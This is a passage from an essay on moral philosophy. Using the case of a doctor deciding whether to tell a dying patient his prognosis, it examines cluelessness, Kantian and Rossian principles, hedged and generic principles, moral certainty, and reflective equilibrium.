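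Those predictions are the main difficulty. James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have no idea what most consequences of their acts will be. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* trace his argument to acts that affect which people come to exist. If the doctor spends twenty minutes telling the man his prognosis, she leaves work late and delays a colleague, who then conceives a different child that night than he otherwise would have. That child and its descendants will do countless things the other child would not have done, and the effects the doctor can foresee are tiny by comparison.

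Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, considers two hopes of escaping this conclusion and rejects both. One is that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. But the differences between two children's lives don't die away, and they may matter far more than one conversation. The other hope is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Suppose that telling the man has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and makes 10,000 unforeseeable differences, each worth 1 unit and each as likely to be bad as good. If they are independent, the average size of their combined effect, whether good or bad, is about:

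√(2 × 10,000 / π) ≈ 80 units

The chance that telling will turn out better than silence is then only about 50.4 per cent. Greaves accepts a conclusion of this kind, but denies that it leaves people without guidance. Telling could lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but it is equally plausible that silence would. Each unforeseeable difference is as likely to be good as bad, so its expected value is zero, and the expected benefit of telling is still 1 unit.

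Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, according to which possibilities are equally likely if the evidence favours none of them. That principle can give contradictory results. If someone takes a book from an unfamiliar shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails. Medical statisticians rely on restricted versions of it, and the paired stories about dictators match so exactly that it would be arbitrary to think one more likely than the other.

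She thinks there is a real problem when people have substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Its evaluators count the young children it saves, but saving them also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments for and against thinking this change is good, and its effect may be larger than the benefit to the children. Because these arguments don't mirror one another, no principle of indifference requires anyone to treat them as equally strong.

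The doctor could face the same problem if her choice will set the practice of the whole ward. Suppose telling patients brings them a direct benefit of 10 units. It might also lead other people to trust the hospital and come in earlier, which would be worth 100 units, or frighten them away, at a loss of 100. If the probability of greater trust is *q*, the expected value of telling rather than keeping silent is:

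10 + 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 200*q* − 90

Telling is better if *q* is above 0.45. If the doctor's evidence only narrows *q* to between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value could be anything from −30 to 50. Greaves compares several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every reasonable probability, so she may do either. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any reasonable probability, so she may do neither. A utilitarian who knows that happiness is all that matters still has to choose between these rules.

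*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the harmless cases and the troubling ones fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that ranking acts by their consequences until the end of history makes no sense on one understanding, and on another involves a startling assumption about what would have happened otherwise. There may be no fact about exactly how the next thousand years would have gone if the doctor had kept silent. A utilitarian can avoid this worry by ranking acts according to their expected value, but that depends on her evidence and can change whenever she learns more.

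A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that the question of what fundamentally matters comes before whether people can reliably track it. This defends utility as a standard for judging acts, but the doctor also wants a guide for choosing them, and Mill offered only a modest one. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, he wrote that most good acts are meant to benefit particular people, and that the person acting seldom needs to think beyond them except to avoid violating anyone's rights. Later in the chapter he compared secondary principles to a traveller's landmarks. He held that people still have much to learn about the effects of their acts, and that the rules they derive from utility can be improved indefinitely.

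Mill saw no defect in this, because people can keep correcting the rules they use to pursue a goal without doubting the goal itself. But the doctor doubted the rules, so being sure of the goal doesn't resolve the doubt.

### Kant's test and the description of an act

Kant claimed that the moral law binds every rational being and does not rest on experience. If his arguments succeed, the principle has the kind of justification the doctor wanted. However, she still has to describe her case before she can apply the principle. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Kant's test of universal law is useless without an account of which descriptions of an action are relevant.

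The doctor has already found that if every doctor falsely reassured dying patients to spare them distress, patients would have little reason to believe a reassurance. She could instead state the maxim of the same act as falsely reassuring a 45-year-old man in bed 14 on a rainy Thursday. If every doctor acted on that maxim, hardly anyone would notice. Or she might say that she is only waiting for the patient to ask. If every doctor did that, patients would learn to ask, and the practice could continue without deceiving anyone.

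Kantians have a good reply to the maxim about bed 14. The bed is not part of the doctor's intention, because she would offer the same reassurance to a man in bed 15. The reply is less helpful when two descriptions of her intention are both plausible. Suppose the doctor says, "Let's concentrate on making you comfortable." She may believe that she is waiting for a question when she is really hoping that the man will draw the wrong conclusion. Kant thought that even strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers a person's motives.

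O'Neill finds help in Kant's later work on reflective judgement, the search for a concept that fits a particular case. Kant's strategies for this search, as O'Neill develops them, include allowing for differences in what people know, listening to their reasons and thinking from everyone else's standpoint. A doctor who describes her silence as protecting the man can ask whether he would describe it that way or say that she was managing him. These strategies can expose a self-serving description, but they don't guarantee a single correct one.

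Even a correct description of a situation does not always settle what to do. O'Neill gives the example of someone who comes to see a young person's religious conversion as brainwashing but must still decide whether and how to intervene.

### The regress of application

O'Neill's point that no rule can replace judgement comes from *The Analytic of Principles*, part of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant argued that any rule for applying a rule would itself take judgement to apply, so adding more rules never removes the need for judgement.

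For example, the doctor accepts the rule "Never deceive a patient" but doesn't know whether silence counts as deception. A colleague offers a second rule, that silence is deception if the patient will predictably draw a false conclusion from it. The doctor must then judge whether the man's vague hope of improvement is a conclusion, and whether she could have predicted it. More definitions might help, but at some point she has to recognise that the case fits a rule without consulting another one.

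Kant describes a physician who may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them, yet stumble when he applies them. He may lack natural judgement, or he may not have had enough training through examples and practice. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement but often make people less precise, because people can come to use rules as formulas without understanding them. Still, someone who replaces examples with Kant's principles needs examples to learn how to apply those principles.

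Wittgenstein discussed a similar regress in section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. If people could follow a rule only by interpreting it, any act could be made to fit the rule on some interpretation, so the rule would guide nobody. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which people show in what they call following or breaking the rule. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) describes how particularists use this idea to argue, as McDowell does, that a kind person need not be following a code.

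Rules are still useful despite the regress. Someone who has learned to add can add two numbers nobody has added before, and other people will agree with her answer. Most doctors would also agree that telling a dying man he is cured deceives him, even if they had never met such a case. But when trained people disagree, as they do about silence, repeating the rule more firmly won't settle the matter.

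O'Neill replies on Kant's behalf that a principle can exclude some acts without determining exactly what to do. The doctor could lie to the man, tell his wife without his permission, keep silent, ask him what he wants to know, or tell him at once. A principle against deceiving people or bypassing their decisions excludes the lie and probably the conversation with his wife. She can reject those two options without learning from another twenty cases, even though the principle may leave the other three open.

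### Ross's duties and Sartre's student

A theory with several principles can leave open which one should prevail when they conflict. If Ross's principles are self-evident, justifying them does not require more cases. But he did not claim that his list was complete, and he gave no general ranking of the principles on it.

The doctor has duties not to cause the man needless pain and to help him. Ross derived the duty not to lie from an implicit promise people make when they enter a conversation. It is unclear whether a doctor also implicitly promises to volunteer bad news. Even if she does, she has to weigh that promise against the distress the news may cause. Since Ross thought such a judgement could only be probable, he saw much truth in calling the right act a fortunate one.

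A fixed ranking of duties would be worse than no ranking. If keeping promises always came before helping people, the doctor would have to leave a bleeding patient to keep a lunch appointment. If helping people always came first, she would have to break a promise whenever she could do slightly more good elsewhere. She could instead give each duty a weight and multiply it by what is at stake, but it is hard to see how anyone could find the weights without considering cases.

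A well-known example of such a conflict is the student in Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate with the occupiers, and his mother lived only for her remaining son. He would certainly help her if he stayed, while leaving would let him serve a much larger cause but might land him in a Spanish camp or behind a desk.

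Sartre argued that no moral code could settle whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to fight, and he used Christian and Kantian ethics as examples. Christian teaching requires the student to love his neighbour, but both his mother and his fellow fighters could count as his neighbour. Kant's ethics forbids him to treat anyone merely as a means, but Sartre thought he would be treating the fighters that way if he stayed and his mother that way if he left. The student could not rely on the strength of his feelings either, because he would learn how much he loved his mother only by staying with her. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

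Sartre applies Kant too hastily. The student doesn't use the fighters merely as a means by staying at home, just as a nurse doesn't use firefighters by not becoming one. A Kantian could say that he has a duty to help others but some freedom in choosing whom to help, so he may do either. Ross could say that one choice is better, though the student can't be certain which. Both replies are coherent, but he still has to decide. The Kantian verdict is complete even though it permits both acts, while on Ross's view there is a correct answer that the student can't use because he can't tell which it is.

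O'Neill points out that even if some moral conflicts are tragic and irresolvable, not all of them need be. The doctor, unlike the student, can ask a question that may make her conflict disappear. If the man says he wants to know the truth, his distress at hearing it is a much weaker reason for silence.

### Holton's "that's it" clause

Richard Holton's principled particularism denies that any finite set of principles is enough, but his part of *Particularism and Moral Theory* explains how a principle can still justify a verdict. He starts from the particularist argument that, for any principle on which acts of a given description are right, someone can always imagine a further feature that would make such an act wrong. If the principle allows for that feature, she can imagine another, and so on.

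If a new fact can overturn a moral verdict, the verdict seemingly can't be deduced from principles and facts, because adding a premise to a deductively valid argument can't make it invalid. Suppose a doctor reasons that her patient has decisions to make, that doctors should offer such patients their prognosis, and that she should therefore offer him his. Then she imagines that he has already asked her not to tell him. If this extra fact defeats her conclusion, the conclusion never followed from her premises alone.

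Holton's remedy is to add a premise that he calls "That's it". It states that no further true principle and facts supersede the ones in the argument, meaning that no more specific set of conditions holds that leads to an incompatible verdict. The principle must contain the same condition. The doctor's argument becomes:

1. The man has decisions to make that depend on his prognosis.
2. If a patient has such decisions to make, and that's it, his doctor should offer him his prognosis.
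3. That's it.
4. So the doctor should offer him his prognosis.

This argument is valid. If the man has asked not to know, premise 3 is false, and the doctor needs a different argument. But if he hasn't asked, the fact that he could have is no objection to the conclusion.

Holton compares ethics, as principled particularism describes it, with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, but each truth still follows from some set of axioms. To avoid triviality, Holton has to exclude principles with irrelevant padding. Suppose someone defends the false principle that doctors should lie to dying patients, if that's it. The "that's it" condition fails whenever a more specific principle applies. In any case where lying is wrong, the defender could cite a padded principle that forbids lying to dying patients if grass is green. This principle is more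 specific, so the condition would fail and the case couldn't refute the false principle. Holton admits that it isn't obvious how to work out the details of the exclusion.

The doctor wanted to know whether her twenty cases had left out anything that matters. She still faces that question with the clause added, because she has to know whether premise 3 is true. Holton accepts that principles have a very limited role in discovering what is right, because people can't be sure which principles to start with. Their main role is to justify a verdict. He also accepts that nobody can be certain the clause is true if there are infinitely many principles and facts.

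Still, infinitely many possible exceptions need not create much doubt. Suppose the likeliest exception has a probability of 2.5 per cent and each further one is half as likely as the one before. The chance that at least one of them holds is at most:

2.5% + 1.25% + 0.625% + … = 5%

The doctor could then be at least 95 per cent confident in premise 3 without checking every possibility. But she would need grounds for these figures, which would probably include what she knows about patients. The clause lets someone who disagrees with her object by naming the fact or principle she has overlooked.

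Holton points out that utilitarians need a similar clause. A list of pleasures and pains doesn't determine the best act unless it is complete and covers every available act. If the doctor considers only telling the man and keeping silent, she may calculate both values correctly and still miss the better option of asking him what he wants to know. To conclude that only one act is right, she also has to assume that no principle other than utility is relevant.

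### Moral principles as generics

Moral principles may not be meant to settle particular cases. Thakral, in *Moral Principles as Generics*, argues that "lying is wrong" resembles generic statements such as "tigers are striped". A generic can be true despite exceptions, and it doesn't specify how many there are. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only fertile females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease", although most ticks don't. They reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are.

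In support, Thakral notes that adding "usually" or "typically" to "stealing is wrong" changes its meaning only slightly, as it does with many generics. He allows that some moral principles may have no exceptions, just as "bishops move diagonally" seems to have none in chess. A committed Kantian might understand "lying is wrong" differently, but Thakral answers that his evidence concerns how people ordinarily speak, whatever their ethical theory.

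If he is right, a doctor can know that lying is wrong and still lack justification for concluding that this lie is wrong. Thakral therefore recommends more caution in drawing verdicts from principles, though he thinks principles may be fundamental to how people acquire moral knowledge. To apply the principle about lying, the doctor would have to know whether it is more like the statement about tigers, which makes it reasonable to expect the next tiger to have stripes, or the one about ticks, which doesn't make it reasonable to expect the next tick to be infected. The principle doesn't contain that information, so she would have to get it from cases or from an account of why lying is wrong.

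The account is plausible for many everyday principles, but it is weaker evidence about moral theory. People who speak loosely about lying might still be approximating an exact principle they haven't found. Similarly, "heavy things fall" is a generic with exceptions, but precise laws underlie it.

### What absolute prohibitions cost

Someone who wants a final answer may prefer a principle that allows no exceptions. If a doctor may never tell a patient something about his illness that she believes to be false, she need not consider whether a particular patient would be happier with a lie. If the prohibition is true, no new case could justify such a lie.

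Such prohibitions also have the practical advantage that a person can obey any number of them at once by refraining from every forbidden act, as long as refraining is not itself forbidden. Absolute duties to help can conflict as soon as two people need help at the same time. A prohibition on lying may also keep the doctor from being persuaded by clever arguments that occur to her only when the truth would be awkward.

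A wider prohibition settles more cases but is harder to accept. In an essay of 1797, Kant held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Many people find this harder to believe than any argument for the rule. By contrast, almost nobody would defend lying to a patient to keep billing him for useless treatment, but a rule against that settles very few of the questions a doctor faces.

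Uncertainty raises the price further, a problem that Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pressed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Suppose the doctor may never give a drug that the patient has refused, and an unconscious man's notes leave a 4 per cent chance that he refused the one he needs. If any chance of a refusal is too much, she can treat hardly anyone who is unconscious. If the rule applies only above 5 per cent, she may treat him. But she may then treat thirty such patients one after another, although the chance that at least one of them had refused is:

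1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

A defender can say that the rule forbids only knowingly giving a drug the patient has refused. That avoids the problem, but the rule then leaves open how much risk of wronging a patient the person giving the drug may take.

The demand for clean hands can also lead people to withdraw. O'Neill discusses R. F. Holland, who defended an "absolute ethics" of forgoing and non-intervention that required people to forgo politics. She doubts that forgoing things is enough to keep anyone uncompromised. A doctor who refuses to lie might also refuse to join the committee that sets the ward's policy, because its members make compromises. She would tell no lies herself, but other patients would still hear them.

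### Whether principles inherit their authors' experience

A sceptic can argue that principles offer no escape from the one-sided examples that misled the doctor, because the people who formulate principles have learned from one-sided examples too. Mill, for example, treated truthfulness as a sacred rule in *Utilitarianism*, but said that all moralists acknowledge exceptions. He gave two examples of when a person might rightly withhold a fact, even by denying it, and one was keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill.

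To derive this exception from the principle of utility, Mill also needed a belief about what bad news does to sick people, which doctors of his time probably shared. Doctors wrote the American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, without a vote by the patients it concerned, and in it they warned physicians against being too ready to give gloomy prognoses.

The bias can also enter through the words in a principle, since someone may accept an impartial principle but apply it with a biased sense of who has a life of their own to direct. Kant, for example, required people to treat humanity always as an end, but he denied women and servants the status of active citizens. O'Neill's complaint that problem-centred ethics adopts the professions' own accounts of problems applies here too. She cites William Ruddick's warning about the "legalization" of philosophy, in which current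 court cases determine which issues philosophers discuss.

Defenders of principles can answer that a principle's origin does not determine whether it is true. A sound argument for Kant's principle remains sound whatever Kant thought about women. A general principle can also expose the prejudices of the people who hold it. Mill used utilitarian arguments to support votes for women. Jeremy Bentham, an earlier utilitarian, held that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and so extended moral concern far beyond the custom of his society. A principle about suffering already applied to animals, while examples that left out their suffering might never have led anyone to include them.

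This is a strong defence when the principle has independent support. It is much weaker when people accept a principle because it fits their judgements about cases, since any bias in the cases will then affect the principle. The same is true if people adjust the principle and their judgements until the two agree. A biased principle may also do more damage than a biased habit. A doctor who habitually withholds distressing news from elderly patients may hesitate to withhold it from a man of forty-five. If she has turned the habit into the principle that doctors should withhold distressing news, she may apply it to him without hesitating.

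On the other hand, people can dispute a principle more easily than a habit. Nobody on the ward had to defend keeping silent in twenty separate cases. If the consultants posted a notice saying that they would deceive patients for their own comfort, patients could object to it. The notice would not make the consultants listen, but it would help the young doctor see what she had been learning from her twenty cases.

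### What each theory closes and leaves open

If true, each of these theories can settle something about a new case in advance. We would still need to learn more about the case, and only some of the theories are said to be justified without relying on cases.

| Theory | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What makes an act right | Which act will have the best consequences, how to act on evidence that is hard to weigh, and how to improve secondary rules |
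| Kant's ethics | Whether certain maxims, such as one of false reassurance, are permissible | How to describe the act, whether a borderline case falls under the rule, and which of the remaining acts to choose |
| Ross's prima facie duties | That certain considerations always count | How much each one counts when they conflict, and whether the list is complete |
| Holton's hedged principles | What follows if nothing else is relevant | Whether anything else is relevant |
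| Principles as generics | That a kind of act is wrong in general | Whether this act is an exception, and how common exceptions are |
| Absolute prohibitions | Whether a forbidden act could ever be right | Everything the prohibition does not cover, including how much risk of a forbidden result a person may take |

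## Grounds for confidence without a final answer

The doctor has to speak to her patient this afternoon, even though no theory has settled every question about him. Four accounts suggest that she can be confident in a judgement she might later revise. Each gives a different source of support for that judgement: convictions that need no evidence, the way her beliefs fit together, the society around her, or how carefully she has described the case.

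### Convictions that do not rest on evidence

Nigel Pleasants thinks that some moral convictions are more basic than any evidence for them. His argument adapts *On Certainty* (1969), a collection of Wittgenstein's late notes, many of them about G. E. Moore. Moore had held up his hands before an audience, said "Here's one hand and here's another", and claimed to have proved that things exist outside the mind. Wittgenstein did not doubt that Moore had hands, but he objected to Moore's claim to know it. Someone who claims to know something should be able to give grounds for it, and Moore could offer no grounds more certain than the fact that he had hands. If Moore doubted that, he would have no better reason to trust his eyes. Wittgenstein thought that people show this sort of certainty in how they act, for example when they reach for a cup. He compared such certainties to the hinges of a door,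 because people's questions and doubts depend on them.

Pleasants (2009), in *Wittgenstein and Basic Moral Certainty*, makes a parallel argument about killing. Don Marquis explained the wrongness of killing by the valuable future that the victim loses. If that were the whole explanation, murdering a ninety-year-old patient would wrong the victim much less than murdering a twenty-year-old patient. But people do not consider a murder less wrong because the victim had already lived a long life. When the explanation and the judgement conflict, people keep the judgement, so the judgement cannot depend on the explanation. Pleasants concludes that the wrongness of killing is a basic moral certainty, a conviction that people do not base on evidence but take for granted in ordinary moral reasoning. He thinks they could not argue about abortion or euthanasia without it.

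This is a good argument that people's confidence does not depend on theories like Marquis's, but it doesn't show that no such theory is true. People were sure that apples fall long before anyone could explain why, and the explanation was still worth having.

If Pleasants is right, the doctor may act very firmly on some judgements. If a colleague proposes killing the man for his kidneys to save two other patients, the doctor may refuse without first working out why killing is wrong. If the colleague has an ingenious argument that she can't answer, she may reasonably conclude that it contains a mistake she hasn't found.

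Few of her decisions are like this one, though. Fairhurst (2019), in *Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties*, uses two cases of euthanasia to argue that people can meaningfully doubt whether killing an innocent person is wrong. *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist* defends moral certainties against this criticism. Pleasants had already allowed that the certainty applies to paradigm cases, not every possible case. He thinks killing may not be wrong when it ends unbearable suffering, and that the badness of such suffering is itself a basic certainty. Even if he is right, a doctor whose patient begs her to end his life has two conflicting certainties, and neither settles which should prevail.

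### Societies that were certain of wrongs

Critics of Pleasants, including Stefan Rummens and Robert Brice, object that other societies have not shared this certainty. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people, and slave-owning societies treated human beings as property. Brice adds that the words "innocent" and "person" mean different things in different ways of life.

Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, replies that all societies have the certainty that killing is wrong and all allow exceptions to it. On his account, Germans under the Nazis did not stop believing that killing was wrong. They learned to treat whole groups as exceptions by classing them as dangerous and as less than full persons. He also cites historians who hold that people in slave societies could see that slaves suffered terribly but regarded slavery as natural and inevitable. He compares this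 with the way people now feel sorry for those dying of hunger abroad, regret that nothing can be done, and change the subject.

Pleasants also cites as evidence that Himmler and Eichmann were visibly distressed by scenes of mass killing that they believed to be justified. He takes this as a sign that they were still certain that killing is wrong. But a medical student may feel sick at her first operation, and nobody infers from this that surgery is wrong. The distress Himmler and Eichmann felt also did very little to help their victims.

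Even if the history is right, the reply weakens the account as a source of justified confidence. A conviction that everyone shares, including the people who ran the death camps, can't protect those whom a society has learned to treat as exceptions. The exceptions can also feel as certain as the rule. Pleasants suggests testing for a basic certainty by imagining someone who asserts it or asks for a reason, but this test detects whatever people take for granted, whether or not they should. If a guest announced at dinner that it was wrong to kill people, the others would wonder what was the matter with him. But guests at a slaveholder's table might have reacted the same way to someone who asked what right their host had to own the cook.

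O'Neill quotes an example that supports this worry, although it was meant to do the opposite. R. W. Beardsmore, another philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, argued in 1969 that a man who had grown up regarding suicide, murder and adultery as evils could not coherently ask himself whether they were virtues. Few people would call suicide a virtue now, but many who grew up thinking it evil have asked themselves whether it is evil, and their question made sense.

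Pleasants denies that his view favours the status quo. The certainty he describes underlies the opinions of conservatives and radicals alike, and he distinguishes it from the attitude of someone who thinks her opinions infallible. This is a fair answer to the charge that he wants to protect particular opinions, but each person still has to find out which of her convictions are basic and which are only local.

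### Manhire's criticism

In *Unravelling Moral Certainty*, Ryan Manhire (2022) argues that the whole discussion wrongly starts from sentences such as "Murder is wrong", treating them as if they had a clear meaning even when nobody is using them to say anything to anyone. Pleasants and his allies agree that people show moral certainty only in what they do and say. Yet they keep returning to these sentences, which Manhire argues stops them from looking at how people actually think about murder.

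Manhire's main example is the song "XXX" (2017) by Kendrick Lamar, a rapper who grew up amid gang killings in Compton, California. In many of his lyrics, Lamar asks listeners to see one another as human beings. In this song, a friend whose only son has been murdered phones to ask Lamar to pray for him. Lamar answers that if his own son were killed, he would kill in return, then walk into court and admit it. Manhire argues that Lamar is struggling with a moral question and is neither mad nor indifferent to human life, but does not claim that this killing would be right. Philosophers who think there is nothing to say about murder except that it is wrong will miss this struggle.

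Pleasants could reply that the song is powerful only because the man thinking about killing already finds it terrible. On his view, a murderer does not lose the certainty that murder is wrong. Manhire could accept much of this and still object to the use of the sentence. *Is the wrongness of murder a universal moral hinge?* (Manhire, 2025) criticizes a "dualistic picture" in which moral certainty is both a set of propositions beyond doubt and something that exists only in the way people act.

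The criticism matters to the doctor because she might turn her certainty about one case into a general premise. She is certain that she must not kill this man for his kidneys. If she restates this as "Killing is wrong" and then applies it to switching off another patient's ventilator, she has extended her certainty from a case that justifies it to one where people reasonably disagree.

A conviction that doesn't rest on evidence can also change without new evidence. Wittgenstein compared what people take for granted to a river-bed, which shifts far more slowly than the water flowing over it. In *Shouldered In and Out of the Reality of Mortality*, Manhire considers two much more sudden changes. During the coronavirus pandemic, it struck a writer that she could easily die sooner rather than later. It struck a philosopher with a one-year-old daughter that she would survive him. Both suspected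 they must have known this already, but Manhire regards the experiences as fundamental moral changes. Something similar could happen to the doctor at the bedside of a man not much older than she is. She has always known that patients die, so she would learn no new fact, but she might never again find it natural to talk to one of them only about rest.

### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

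Most of the doctor's decisions are open to argument, and for these she might look for support in how well her beliefs fit together. John Rawls described a method for this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with her considered judgements, those she makes when calm, informed and with nothing to gain from a particular answer. She looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

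Some judgements carry more weight than others in this process. Rawls gave the examples of our convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called such convictions "provisional fixed points" because any acceptable theory of justice has to fit them unless someone finds a strong reason to give them up.

Suppose the doctor starts with this principle:

*Tell every patient the truth about his illness.*

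She remembers a woman who asked her last spring not to say how long she had left. The doctor is confident that it would have been wrong to tell her anyway. She was calm when she formed this judgement, she gained nothing by it, and she still holds it after hearing the arguments on the other side. The principle was only a rough summary, so she changes it:

*Offer every patient the truth about his illness, and let him decline it.*

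The new principle fits the woman's case but conflicts with another of the doctor's judgements, that her colleagues were right to keep silent with patients over seventy when the families asked them to. This time she has good reason to distrust the judgement, because she formed it while in awe of her seniors and nobody had asked the patients what they wanted. She therefore keeps the principle and gives up the judgement.

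The doctor may now act on her principle without thinking it final. Rawls accepted that further reflection can upset an equilibrium. For example, if a patient with infectious tuberculosis refused to hear his diagnosis and went home to share a bedroom with his children, she would have to revise the principle again.

Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian, objected that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still all be prejudices. Adjusting them to one another makes them tidier, but he saw no reason to think it makes them true. A small calculation shows when agreement among beliefs adds support. Suppose the doctor has no opinion about whether silence is right, and three sources each say that it is wrong. If each source is right 70 per cent of the time and they are independent, the probability that silence is wrong becomes:

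0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If all three opinions come from the same teacher, the probability stays at 70 per cent. If the sources are no more reliable than a coin toss, it stays at 50 per cent even when they agree. Agreement between beliefs supports them only if some were trustworthy to begin with and they did not all come from one source.

A consultant in 1961 could easily have passed Rawls's test. He believed that doctors should spare patients useless distress, that keeping silent had gone well, and that patients did not want to know. These beliefs supported one another, and most of his colleagues shared them.

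Defenders of the method answer that he had reached only a narrow equilibrium. Rawls distinguished this from wide reflective equilibrium, an idea Norman Daniels developed in 1979. In the wide version, a person also considers rival principles and the theories that bear on them, including theories about what people are like and what role morality plays in their lives. Daniels required some of these background theories to have support independent of the same moral judgements. The consultant would have had to consider the surveys in which most patients said they wanted to know. He could not dismiss them just because silence seemed right to him, so he would have had reason to revise at least one of his three beliefs.

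This is a good reply, because it explains what was wrong with the consultant's position without assuming that silence was wrong. It works less well when prejudice has shaped the background theories too. Defenders of slavery believed that biology, history and scripture supported them. A person can also sincerely try to consider everything relevant and still leave out what she has learned to regard as irrelevant. The surveys existed in 1961, but the consultants paid little attention to them.

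### Confidence as a social state

Bernard Williams doubted that a theory of what to believe could give people the conviction they need to live by. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he asked what could sustain people's ethical convictions once they have reflected on them and realised that others live differently. He rejected the idea that conviction should be a kind of certainty, because he did not expect ethical inquiry to converge on a single account of the world as science might. He also rejected the idea that people decide on their convictions, since a convinced person does not feel that she could just as well have chosen the opposite view.

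Williams proposed the idea of confidence instead. He meant a state that people are in, whereas this report has so far used "moral confidence" to mean a readiness to judge and act that has to be justified. Individuals have confidence in Williams's sense, but he thought it was mainly a social phenomenon that depends on upbringing, institutions and public discussion.

A doctor who tells patients the truth today has a great deal of such support. The law requires consent, her medical school taught her how to give bad news, and her colleagues would question her if she kept silent. She doesn't rebuild the case for honesty before each conversation, and doing so would leave her little time to see patients. Her confidence can survive reflection if she can read about the doctors of 1961, understand why they thought as they did, and still tell patients the truth.

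Williams did not want people to protect confidence from argument. He thought anyone who tried to produce it by suppressing argument would probably fail, and would sacrifice other valuable things in the attempt. He saw confidence as one good among several, and thought people could give up too much for it.

The obvious objection is that people can have this confidence without deserving it. The doctors of 1961 had the support of hospitals, teachers and professional codes, and they became surer after discussing the question with one another. They do seem to have been confident, but their confidence gave their patients no reason to trust them.

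Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) suggests a reply. Williams considers people who accept an arrangement because those who benefit from it taught them to, and asks whether they would still do so if they properly understood how they came to accept it. The young doctor learned to stay silent from consultants who would write her references and who avoided many painful conversations by staying silent. Once she sees this, she may well lose confidence in what they taught her. But a woman whose parents taught her not to hit her brother can understand that they wanted a quiet house and still think they were right.

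The test catches some undeserved confidence, but it depends on how a person responds to learning where her beliefs came from. A hospital consultant who had fully absorbed his profession's outlook might learn where his beliefs came from and stay just as confident. His patients could help him more, provided the hospital gave them a way to complain and he had a reason to listen. Whether institutional support makes confidence more deserved therefore depends on whom the institution allows to speak.

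### Describing the case with other people in view

O'Neill starts from an earlier stage of the doctor's thinking. Rawls's method adjusts more general principles to more specific ones, and on O'Neill's reading it constructs a theory without yet applying it. Before the doctor can apply a theory, she has to choose among descriptions of her silence that might all be true. She could describe it as protecting a frightened patient, as avoiding a quarrel with the consultant, or as letting a father lose his last chance to plan for his children.

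Kant distinguished determinant judgement, in which a person already has a concept and asks whether a case falls under it, from reflective judgement, in which the person looks for a description that fits the case. Some of the strategies O'Neill draws from Kant have already helped the doctor question a self-serving description of her silence. Others include asking who benefits, remembering that people may not achieve what they intend, and trying to widen one's horizon.

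O'Neill writes, "Principles without appraisals are empty; appraisals without principles are impotent." If the doctor asks who benefits from silence, she may notice that it spares her an awful conversation. If she compares what silence is meant to do with what it does, she may wonder whether the man is calm or lying awake guessing. She might then describe the situation quite differently, but she would still have to decide what to do.

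These strategies offer modest support. A doctor who has used them has some reason to think that people with quite different habits could see why she describes the case as she does. They could also dispute her description, because the strategies require her to listen. O'Neill adds that people need to reflect even when they all agree, since a consensus may be unwarranted. The same caution applies to anyone reassured by a profession's confidence.

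The strategies are principles only in a weak sense. Kant wrote that reflective judgement "stands in need of a principle", and "think from the standpoint of everyone else" is a general statement about what to do. But it guides inquiry and does not set a standard of right action. A swindler could use most of these strategies to understand his victims better, and O'Neill accepts that even hostile or manipulative people need them. The strategies must therefore be combined with moral principles before they can support a moral verdict.

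Thinking from everyone's standpoint may have more moral content than it appears to, because a person must already have some idea of who counts as having a standpoint. A slave-owning planter could have consulted every other planter, the merchants and the bishop, and believed that he had considered everyone. O'Neill allows people to use moral principles as further questions about a case, such as whether anyone has suffered an injustice. That question might have helped the planter, but only if he asked it about the people he owned. O'Neill also warns that a fixed list of such questions would turn reflection into a moral catechism.

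The strategies can reveal a gap that nobody suspected, but mainly when they lead a person to consult somebody else. In the earlier case of the man of seventy-five who wants to see his estranged brother, a doctor who tries to imagine his standpoint from her office will draw on her past patients, none of whom mentioned a brother. She will probably picture an old man who wants to be left in peace. If she asks him whether there is anything he would like to settle, he may tell her about his brother.

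Asking a patient is a better way to find a rare need than collecting more cases. When she chose twenty patients at random, she was likely to miss a group that made up only one patient in a hundred. But suppose a patient with an unusual need would mention it half the time when asked an open question. She then has an even chance of learning about this man's need, whether he shares it with one patient in five or with nobody else in the hospital. She doesn't have to know beforehand which feature makes him different.

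This works only if the person can answer and dares to be honest. The unconscious patient can't answer, and a man who depends on the doctor for his morphine may tell her what he thinks she wants to hear. In such cases she would need to ask someone less afraid, or make it safer for him to speak.

### How firmly to act on a revisable judgement

The four accounts give the doctor different answers about how firmly she may act, and different reasons for thinking again.

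| Account | How firmly she may act | What should make her reconsider |
|---|---|---|
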